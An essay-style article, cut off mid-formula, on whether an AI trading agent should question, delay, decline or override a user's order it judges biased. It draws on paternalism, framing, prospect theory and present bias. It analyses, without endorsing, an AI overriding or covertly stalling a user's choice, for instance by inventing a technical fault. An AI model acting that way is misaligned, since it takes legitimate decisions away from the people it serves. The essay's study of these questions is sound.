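# Whether an AI should correct human preferences it judges biased

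## What it means for an AI to correct a preference

An AI system corrects a preference when it moves the outcome away from what a person asked for because it judges the request to be biased. Corrections range from a question to an override, in which the system replaces the person's decision with its own. The alternative is deference, in which the system carries out the person's decision even when it judges that decision mistaken. Choosing between the two is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Moral philosophers have argued over the underlying question, whether anyone may overrule a competent adult for that adult's own good, since at least John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Behavioural economists have since catalogued the errors that lead others to want to intervene.

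When chatbots could only talk, it mattered less whether an AI should correct a user's preferences, because the user still had to act on what they read. An AI agent can place the order, move the money or send the message itself, so its view of the user's reasoning can take effect before the user has reviewed the decision.

### An order to sell at 11 pm

Suppose a user holds £20,000 in an index fund, and the fund falls by 20%, to £16,000. At 11 pm the user tells an AI agent with access to the account to sell everything. The user may be panicking, or may need the money for a reason the agent cannot see, such as a house deposit due that week or a job that ended that afternoon. The agent cannot tell which from the wording of the order. Arithmetic does not help much either, because the fund must rise by 25% to get back to £20,000, and nobody knows whether it will do so before the user needs the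 money.

In a second version, the user wrote to the agent months earlier, while prices were calm, "Don't let me sell in a panic." That is a standing instruction, a request made in advance about how to treat later requests. It conflicts with tonight's order only if the user is selling in a panic, and the user never said what would count as panic.

Products of this kind include the trading agents that the American broker Robinhood announced for millions of its users in September 2026, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). Users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. An earlier beta version let customers link an agent that read their balances and order history and traded shares on its own, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has warned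 that agents may go beyond what a user intended, according to the same article. Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* describes the everyday investors who now have these tools as "prone to panicking when markets dip".

A rival broker, Public (2026), also offers agents that follow standing instructions, such as moving any bank balance above $20,000 into investments. The agents ask follow-up questions to pin down the conditions before the customer switches them on. The second version of the case is harder than any of Public's own examples, because panic doesn't give the agent a number to check, as a bank balance does.

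### What an AI might serve

Whether the agent should sell depends partly on what it is meant to serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possibilities. The right-hand column applies them to the sell order.

| The AI serves | What it does | Faced with the sell order |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do, to the letter | Sells every holding in the account |
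| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the words | Sells the fund, and leaves alone anything the user plainly did not have in mind |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Looks at what the user did in earlier falls |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Works out whether the user would still sell with the facts in view and no error in the reasoning |
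| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Weighs the savings against the user's health, sleep and security |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Also counts the claims of other people |

A stated preference is what a person says they want, including any instruction they give to an AI. It covers the first row and, where the words are clear, the second. But people leave things out when they state their preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The traveller gets a very long layover, which they would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

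A revealed preference is a preference inferred from a person's choices. Ellis and Huang tested whether such choices guide an AI better than written instructions do. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then make 13 new choices. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the early choices and another received the instructions. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the later decisions, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When the subjects picked which copy should act for them, they did no better than chance at identifying the more accurate one.

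The gap is small, and the scores need careful interpretation. Ellis and Huang scored each copy against what the subject went on to choose, so a copy that reproduced the subject's mistakes would score well. That is the right measure of how well an agent can imitate someone, but it doesn't show whether the person chose well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long survey from 2024, raises this doubt about revealed preferences in general, listing them as liable to be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. "Adaptive" describes people who have learned to want little because they have had little.

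An informed preference is what a person would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned without error. It is the first item on the list that involves correction. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, and Gabriel accepts that an AI serving one must apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it does observe. He adds that the filter leaves much uncorrected, because a person can be fully informed, reason without error and still want something that harms them or someone else.

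Wellbeing and moral value can each give an AI grounds to set aside even an informed preference. A user who understands the odds and still prefers cash has made no error of reasoning, but the choice may leave them worse off by some objective measure. Values are also the hardest of the six to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is too vague to put into practice, and proposes instead to define values as the criteria people use in choosing for more than instrumental reasons. Rather than choosing only one of the six, Gabriel favours principles that leave room for self-direction within limits set by other people's claims and the person's own interests.

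### What counts as a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm of rationality. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clear example. Patients who hear that 90% of people survive an operation are more likely to choose it than patients who hear that 10% die, though the information is the same. This breaks the norm that a choice should not change with the wording, and the departure is systematic because its direction is predictable. Other norms are more disputed. Suppose someone prefers getting a prize *M* for certain to a chance *p* of a larger prize *H*. If both chances are multiplied by the same fraction *r*, expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires that person to prefer *M* with chance *r* to *H* with chance *pr*. Many people switch. Ellis and Huang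 found that the subjects who most often violated the theory in ways like this were also the hardest to predict, especially from their own written instructions. Selling after a fall breaks no norm by itself, so to call a sale biased, the agent has to name a norm and show that the sale departs from it.

### When a correction is paternalism

According to Dworkin's analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone acts paternalistically towards a person if they interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe that doing so will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's good. Autonomy here means a person's authority and capacity to make decisions about their own life.

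In the first version of the case, an agent that holds the sale until morning for the user's sake meets every condition for paternalism. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" and then sells hardly interferes, so correction is a broader notion than paternalism. How much broader depends on the definition of paternalism. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty, and under that definition a question meant to unsettle the user might qualify.

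The word "only" in Dworkin's last condition matters more for a commercial agent than for a worried friend. A broker that earns fees on invested money has its own reason to keep the user from selling, so an agent it supplies may not be acting only for the user's good.

The second version differs in consent. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. "Don't let me sell in a panic" looks like consented guidance, but at 11 pm the same user seems to be withdrawing that authority.

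Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently informed or voluntary, while hard paternalism also interferes with choices that are. In the usual example, from Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he does. A hard paternalist would at least sometimes hold him back regardless. In the savings case, a soft paternalist might stop the sale just long enough to learn that the user knows what they are doing and means it.

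A separate disagreement is over whether the interference is meant to correct a person's means or their ends. Forcing a seatbelt on someone who prefers safety to convenience corrects their means, while forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair corrects their ends. The sell order could be either. If the user wants the largest possible pension in thirty years, and selling in a panic would shrink it, an agent that objects is correcting their means. If the user has decided they would rather be poorer and stop worrying, an agent that keeps them invested has replaced their goal with one of its own. The philosophical arguments for and against each kind of interference come later, under "When a mistaken choice may be interfered with".

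### Interpreting a request, and protecting other people

An AI can depart from the literal words of a request without correcting the person's preference. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, calls for reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. In both examples the AI is trying to find out what the person means, and the person can confirm this by looking at the result.

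Correction starts once the user's meaning is clear. A user who tells an agent to sell everything and wakes to find that it held off might agree with the decision, but can't say it was what they meant. Asking a question can be either interpretation or correction. Asking whether "everything" includes the shares in a second account is interpretation, while asking whether the user is frightened is a mild correction. Anthropic wants the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. The warning is apt because an AI can present almost any correction as an interpretation by claiming to know what the user really wants.

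Refusing in order to protect other people has a different justification. Suppose that the £20,000 belongs to a child and the user is the trustee. An agent can refuse to sell for the child's sake without judging the user biased, because its reason holds even if the user is thinking perfectly clearly. Anthropic's document likewise distinguishes the people on whose behalf Claude acts from third parties whose interests it should weigh. Real cases mix the two kinds of reason. If a partner also lives on the savings, the agent may have both, and only the reason that concerns the user's judgement needs to be defended as paternalism.

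### The forms a correction can take

Corrections differ in how hard they make it for the person to get their own way. From mild to severe, with the sell order as the example:

- Ask: the agent asks what the money is for, and sells if the user still wants to.
- Inform: it tells the user something that bears on the choice, such as the size of the loss or the note they wrote months ago, and then sells.
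- Delay: it holds the order until morning and tells the user so.
- Change the default: it sets up the confirmation screen so that the fund stays invested unless the user selects "sell".
- Decline: it will not place the order, though the user can still sell by hand.
- Override: it keeps the user invested whatever they say, for instance by blocking the sale.

Changing the default is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing options or changing incentives much. The order is only approximate, because in a fast-falling market, delaying a sale overnight can cost an investor more than refusing to make it when the investor can still sell directly.

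Public health has a well-known precedent for such a scale, the ladder in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Responding to public health threats*. It runs from doing nothing, through providing information and making safer behaviour the default, to removing choice altogether. The council treats doing nothing as an active choice, and an agent that defers is also making one. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Nuffield version for assuming that people have the most autonomy when others leave them alone. The criticism applies to AI agents too, since a user who hears a relevant fact before selling may have more control over the decision.

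Concealment can make a correction worse than its place on the scale suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference. An agent that invents a technical fault to delay the sale therefore does something worse than delaying it openly. The section "Choosing the form of the correction" covers the evidence on how well each form works.

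Before it corrects the order to sell, an agent, or whoever designs it, needs answers to these questions:

1. Does the choice depart from a norm of rationality that someone can name and defend?
2. Is it a passing impulse or a considered wish?
3. What would the person want without the bias?
4. Can the AI infer that from behaviour in which the same biases are at work?
5. If the choice is mistaken, may anyone interfere with it?
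6. Is this AI fit to make the judgement, or should it defer?
7. Which form of correction fits the case?
8. How would anyone find out afterwards whether the correction was right?

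## Deciding whether a choice is biased

Before calling the order to sell biased, an agent has to identify a norm that the order departs from and rule out reasons it cannot see. Suppose the user has to pay a £15,000 house deposit on Friday. The fund is worth £16,000, so a further fall of more than 6.25% would leave them short. Selling tonight then makes sense even if they are sure prices will recover within the year.

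Experimenters get around the problem of hidden reasons by giving everyone the same invented choice and changing one thing about it, most famously the wording.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most (72%) chose A, the safe option.

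A second group of 155 people chose between the same two programmes, this time described in terms of deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Programme C is the same as A, but only 22% chose it, while 78% chose D.

The norm here is description invariance, which holds that wording alone should not change a choice. The groups' choices differed by 50 percentage points, a departure from this norm. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the choice for at least half the students.

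That result is strong evidence that the wording affected the group's choices, but much weaker evidence that any one student was biased. No student saw both versions, and 28% of the first group took the gamble even when the programmes were described in terms of saving lives. If describing the outcomes as deaths pushed students only towards the gamble, then about 28 of every 78 who gambled in the second group would have done so under either wording, and it would be wrong to call more than a third of them biased.

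The experiment also doesn't show which of the two answers is the mistake, and Tversky and Kahneman accept that this isn't obvious. The mistake is clearer in another of their problems, in which 150 people made two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of them took the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined odds to a different group of 86 people, all of them picked the better pair.

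An agent would have similarly good reason to question a user who sells a fund in one account while buying the same fund, at a higher fee, in another. Even then, the user might be moving the fund to an account where it is taxed less.

### Loss aversion and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explain these patterns with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In expected utility theory a person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the state they have got used to. The theory makes two claims about how those gains and losses feel:

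- Losses count for more than gains of the same size. This is loss aversion, and it explains why people turn down a fair bet on the toss of a coin.
- Each extra pound matters less than the one before, in both directions. People therefore tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, and a gamble to a sure loss.

Loss aversion seems to fit the sell order well, but the theory can predict either selling or holding, depending on the sum from which the user measures losses. Suppose that by next week the fund is equally likely to rise or fall by £2,000. If the user has already got used to having £16,000, holding means an even chance of gaining or losing £2,000. The loss counts for more than the equal gain, so the theory predicts selling. If the user still thinks of the money as £20,000, selling means a certain loss of £4,000, while holding means an even chance of losing £2,000 or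 £6,000. The average loss is the same, but the theory now predicts holding, because the third £2,000 of loss hurts less than the second. Tversky and Kahneman describe the same effect in a racegoer who is $140 down and backs a long shot in the last race to get even.

An agent needs to know a user's reference point to tell whether loss aversion influenced their decision to sell. Loss aversion may influence a refusal to sell just as much.

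It is also unclear whether disliking losses is an error. If a further fall would make the user miserable, avoiding it is a benefit, and they may reasonably accept a smaller pension in return. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a person in this position should ask "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" By that standard, a loss-averse investor is wrong only if they misjudge how bad the loss will feel, which is much harder for an agent to establish than whether they dislike losing money.

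### When the wording carries information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks description invariance is a poor norm. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he argues against the idea that governments should nudge people because people's reasoning is systematically flawed. He describes an experiment with a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asks someone to pour half the water into the empty glass and then put the "half-empty" glass at the edge of the table. Both glasses are now half full and half empty, yet most people move the one that started full. They have worked out what the experimenter meant from a choice of words that is logically irrelevant.

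Gigerenzer makes the same argument about the surgery example that Dworkin used. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation can't decide sensibly until they know how many survive without it. The doctor's wording is a clue, because in experiments that Gigerenzer cites, between 80% and 94% of people chose to talk about survival when the operation improved the odds. A patient who hears "90% survive" and leans towards surgery may be picking up an implied recommendation. Gigerenzer also cites a review of 40 framing studies, most of them with hypothetical choices. It found a framing effect for surgery but not for medication or immunisation, and not when the decisions were real.

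*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) makes this kind of objection precise by defining information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. A framing effect shows irrationality only if the descriptions are equivalent in this sense as well as logically. Checking this requires studying how people actually talk, whereas reading the two descriptions is enough to check logical equivalence. For example, people tend to mention a research team's success rate when the team is impressive and its failure rate when it is not, so a listener can infer something from the wording beyond the percentage itself. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a supermarket example, in which the label "75% lean" suggests that most minced beef is fattier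 than this.

The disease problem is harder to explain away. Gigerenzer points out that its safe options are incomplete, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the gambles spell out every outcome. According to him, the effect disappeared when researchers filled in the missing half, which he takes as evidence that people had been reading the incomplete wording as a hint. But the complete wording also shows everyone both the gain and the loss, so the effect might have disappeared because the two versions no longer framed the options differently. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie are more cautious than Gigerenzer and call it an open question whether risky choices like this one work in the same way as descriptions of beef.

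The objection is strongest when a speaker chooses the words, as an AI agent does. Suppose the agent tells the user that selling "locks in a £4,000 loss", and the user changes their mind. The user may have taken the phrase as advice from something that knows more about markets than they do, in which case the change of mind would be poor evidence that the original order was biased. The objection is a much weaker defence of the people who chose the pair of bets that was $10 worse, because no hint in the wording would give them a reason to want less money.

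### Mistakes by the chooser's own standards

One way to avoid the argument over norms is to let the chooser pick the norm. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by the choice once they understood what the rule implied. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

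In the first stage, subjects considered six axioms, general rules that standard theories of choice rely on. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. For each axiom, subjects decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the axiom or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their pay. About 85% accepted each axiom. To check that subjects weren't just agreeing with the experimenter, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in a control version of each axiom that required the opposite, and only about 10% accepted those.

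In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier subjects often broke the axioms on them. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Subjects broke the axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and the ones they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, each subject saw the rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither, and the screen presented these options neutrally.

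| What subjects did about the conflict | Standard axioms (468 conflicts) | Control rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard axiom, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time. This is a good reply to Gigerenzer, because the subjects themselves accepted the norm and then judged that their choices fell short of it. Unlike the disease problem, the method also shows which side of the inconsistency a person wants to abandon.

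The result is less solid for some axioms than for others. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on a single axiom, independence, under which a preference between two lotteries should not change when both are mixed with the same third one. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its control version in 31% as well, so some of them may have been going along with whatever rule was on the screen. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to give up their choices than the axiom, while people who did better were about evenly split. When a user backs down after an AI shows them a rule, the AI should consider that they may only be going along with it.

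Two teams have since re-examined the claim. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. People sided with the standard version more than with the control for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, someone who picks an option out of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second axiom, though the effects were smaller. For some of the other four, there are too few original data to settle much. The control version of one, for example, produced only seven conflicts. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people find the more complicated axioms hard to apply, and so may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

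Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and got nearly the opposite result. They dropped the control rules, which they thought made the standard axioms look good by comparison, and let people revisit all their choices instead of only the inconsistent ones. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms. In one pair, the first lottery offers better odds overall, but there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would hate to learn they had missed the €30 might sensibly choose the second. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

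The two figures conflict less directly than they seem to, because the share of violations that are mistakes depends heavily on what people are choosing between. Both teams chose lotteries that would provoke violations, and Herweg's team chose ones where regret gives people a motive for them. Neither figure can be applied to people selling shares at night, though the method of showing people the conflict and letting them decide which side of it to change still can.

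### Testing the sell order

The easiest test is to look for a missing fact, and the agent can start by asking what the money is for. If the user needs it for a house deposit on Friday, that explains the choice. The user may also be the one missing a fact. For example, they might have misread a headline and believe that the fund is about to close. The problem is then their information, not their reasoning, and the agent can correct it by telling them. If the user won't say what the money is for, the agent has learned nothing about whether the choice is biased, because people are entitled to private reasons.

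Next, the agent can present the choice in both frames. Gigerenzer's remedy for framing is to state a figure in full, as in "90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead". For the sell order, the agent might say, "If you sell, you will have £16,000 in cash, which is £4,000 less than before the fall. If you hold, you will have the same shares as before, worth £16,000 tonight and perhaps more or less next week." The agent can then move the reference point by asking whether the user would put £16,000 of cash into this fund tonight. A user who wouldn't buy and doesn't want to hold consistently prefers cash. A user who would buy but still wants to sell is giving inconsistent answers to nearly the same question, leaving aside tax and fees, but the agent still doesn't know which answer to trust.

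To find out, it can show the user the conflict and see what they revise. This works only with a rule that the user has accepted, and in the first version of the case there may not be one. An agent that supplies its own rule, such as "long-term investors don't sell in a fall", is back to imposing a norm from outside. In the second version the user wrote the rule themselves: "Don't let me sell in a panic." The agent can put that note next to tonight's order and offer three answers of equal prominence:

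- Cancel the order. The sale was a mistake by the user's own standards.
- Cancel the note. The user has changed their mind about the rule, or says so at 11 pm. Whether tonight's view should outweigh the earlier one is a separate question, and it is also the one that present bias raises.
- Keep both, because this isn't panic. This answer is perfectly consistent, and the agent can ask what makes tonight different.

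The agent should also use the test sparingly. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, apparently because they got tired of being asked. If a user dismisses the tenth warning in a month, the agent learns very little about whether the order is a mistake.

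These tests work best on the users who need the least help, because someone who sees the conflict and cancels the order has already corrected the mistake, leaving the agent nothing to override. The hard cases are users who look at both frames, read their own note and still say "sell". Some have good reasons, like the subjects who broke an axiom to avoid regret. Others may be too frightened or confused to take in what they are reading. The tests don't distinguish these groups well, so the agent has the weakest evidence of bias in the cases where it might consider an override.

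### How often a flag would be right

A broker with millions of customers can't have this kind of conversation about every order, so it would probably use an automatic detector to pick out suspicious orders first. Even a detector that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the orders it flags.

Take 1,000 sell orders, of which 100 are real mistakes. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the other orders. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any detector:

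- It flags 80 of the 100 mistakes.
- It also flags 90 of the 900 sound orders.
- It flags 170 orders altogether, and 80 of them, or 47%, are mistakes.

The share of flags that are right is low because sound orders outnumber mistakes nine to one, so even a small error rate among sound orders produces many false alarms. In general, if a proportion *b* of orders are mistakes, and the detector catches a proportion *c* of those and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

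People find this hard when the numbers are given as percentages. Gigerenzer reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to count cases, as in the list above, 87% could. He presents this as evidence that people can learn to reason well about probability. Whoever designs the detector may make a similar mistake, reading "catches 80% of mistakes" to mean that a flag is right 80% of the time.

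The share changes a good deal depending on which part of the detector, or of its use, improves.

| Change to the example | Orders flagged | Real mistakes among them | Share that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| Catch every mistake | 190 | 100 | 53% |
| Wrongly flag 5% of sound orders, not 10% | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| Screen only a riskier group, where 300 in 1,000 orders are mistakes | 310 | 240 | 77% |
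| Put flagged orders through a second, independent check of the same quality | 73 | 64 | 88% |

Catching more mistakes barely helps. Cutting false alarms helps more, as does using the detector only where mistakes are common, such as on large sales within hours of a sharp fall. Adding the second check helps most, but it lets through 36 of the 100 mistakes instead of 20, and it works this well only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Two detectors that both use the time, the size of the sale and the state of the market will both misclassify the sale for the house deposit as panic. Asking the user what the money is for is a better second check because it adds information the first check lacked.

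The required share depends on what the agent does when it flags a choice. If it only asks a question, 47% may be good enough, because the 90 people who knew what they were doing lose only a few seconds each. If it blocks the sale, it will stop more sound orders than mistaken ones, and some of those 90 people will miss a payment.

The share of orders that are mistakes matters most and is also the hardest figure to get. If only 50 of the 1,000 orders were mistakes, the same detector would be right about 30% of the orders it flagged. A designer can't take this share from laboratory experiments, because experimenters pick problems that people tend to get wrong. Nor can they get it by counting the sales that users made just before prices recovered, because the user who had a deposit to pay was right to sell whatever the market did next.

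## Telling an impulse from a considered wish

In the second version of the case, the user told the agent a few months earlier not to let them sell in a panic, and at 11 pm they tell it to sell. Both instructions are stated preferences. The order to sell may be an impulse, but the agent can't conclude that just because it contradicts an earlier plan, since people also drop plans for good reasons.

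### Present bias

Economists often describe impulsive reversals with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula that David Laibson set out in a 1997 paper. A person gives an immediate reward a weight of 1, and a reward after a delay of *t* periods a weight of *β* × *δ*ᵗ. *δ* measures ordinary patience, so a *δ* of 0.99 reduces a reward's value by about 1% for each period of waiting. A *β* below 1 further reduces the value of all delayed rewards by the same proportion, however long the delay. The resulting extra weight on immediate rewards is called present bias.

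Suppose *β* is 0.7, *δ* is 1 and each period is a week. The person can have £100, or £120 a week later.

| When the person chooses | Value of £100 | Value of £120 a week later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day the £100 is available | 100 | 84 | £100 |
| A year before | 70 | 84 | £120 |

This person would take £100 today over any later sum below about £143, but if the £100 were a year away, they would wait an extra week for one more penny.

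Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. If *β* were 1 and *δ* were 0.8, £120 next week would be worth 96 today, and the person would take the £100. They would make the same choice a year ahead, because the extra delay would shrink both values in the same proportion.

To apply the formula to the sell order, the agent has to identify the immediate reward. It could be relief from worry. It probably isn't the cash, which the user won't spend tonight. Suppose the user values the relief at £1,500 and expects selling to cost them £2,000 of their pension. At 11 pm the relief counts in full and the pension loss counts as £1,400, so they sell. Months earlier, when both were in the future, the relief counted as £1,050 and the loss as £1,400, so they wanted to hold. Someone who knew this about themselves would have good reason to write "Don't let me sell in a panic."

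The formula can therefore explain both messages even if the user's circumstances stayed the same. But a change in circumstances can also explain them, if the user wrote the note in spring and found a house in autumn.

### Whether the earlier plan should win

There is a reasonable case for siding with the plan. In the example above, the person prefers to wait for the £120 throughout the year before the payment, and changes their mind only on the day. The earlier preference looks more stable, and the person probably formed it more calmly. People often try to protect their plans from their own impulses. A worker who tends to spend his wages on drink may walk home by a route that avoids the bar, or ask his employer to pay him through the bank.

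Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists critical of paternalism, reply that an inconsistency doesn't show which of the two preferences is the error. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they describe someone who prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year, but takes the $85 when the first year is up. This person discounts a payment by 10% for a year's wait when both payments are in the future, and by 20% when one is available now. Applying either rate throughout, or one in between, would make their choices consistent. They would always take the $100 at 10% and the $85 at 20%.

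There is also no single long-run rate for a paternalist to adopt. Rizzo and Whitman cite early work by Richard Thaler in which people's choices implied annual discount rates of 345% over a month, 120% over a year and 19% over ten years. The formula with *β* and *δ* simplifies this pattern, which is partly why the long-run rate looks like a single number.

They also doubt that the planner sees more clearly than the person who acts. A dieter who orders the dessert may have only just learned how good it looks. Ariel Rubinstein has suggested that people see a large difference between waiting 1 day and waiting 11, but little difference between waiting 101 days and waiting 111. If so, the patient plan may come from failing to picture the delay.

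Regret doesn't settle the question either, because what people regret depends on when they are asked. Rizzo and Whitman cite studies by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan in which guilt about indulgence faded over time while regret about missed pleasures grew. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) adds that regret can be "cheap sentiment" that lets people think of themselves as more prudent than they are.

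These objections are strong against an agent that has seen only the reversal, but weaker as a claim that the two preferences are always on a par. In the example with £100 and £120, making the person consistently impatient would mean discounting money by 30% for every week of waiting, so £1 a year away would be worth less than a millionth of a penny. Few people would stand by that once they saw what it implied. The 20% yearly discount in Rizzo and Whitman's own example is much easier to defend.

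In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who takes predictable changes of mind as a strong sign of irrationality. They think a person who breaks a plan may still be working out what they want, or learning that following the plan means giving up more than they expected. But they concede that someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same plan may be failing to learn, and they mention addiction as a possible example.

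Their 2009 article also suggests looking for evidence by offering people new ways to control themselves and seeing who accepts them. An outsider learns more from this than from hearing people say "I want to save more," because saying so commits them to almost nothing.

### People who limit their own phone use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a very similar experiment. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% also got a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. When the time ran out, the phone blocked the app. Users could change a limit, but only from the next day. Most could also postpone a block, in some cases only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Anyone could opt out of the limits permanently, and about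 4% did.

Although nobody was paid to set a limit, 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, people with the limit-setting feature spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the six apps than people without it. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. A small random group received what they chose, which gave participants a financial reason to answer honestly.

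Allcott and colleagues used a separate treatment to test for habit. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so using the apps less made it easier to keep using them less.

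Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in a model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes, which they measured directly, because it depends on assumptions about how people respond to costs. It also includes the extra use that results when each day's overuse strengthens the habit. An ordinary app might reduce use by less than 22 minutes, because the surveys guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they said was ideal.

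Individuals differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect of self-control problems at more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of participants and less than 10 minutes for 22%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. An agent that restricted everyone by the average amount would interfere with many people who were content with their use.

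Overuse also doesn't mean people would be better off without the apps. The brief estimates the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of the value users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

### How maximising engagement can hurt users

A company that judges its app by time spent would count the extra 48 minutes as a success. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this measure can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

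In their model, a user looks at one item after another, and two systems share control. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 looks ahead and represents what the user actually wants. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, and if it does, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average. Looking at an item means giving up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability *q*.

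A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and the user loses *W* on each. Adding the two parts gives:

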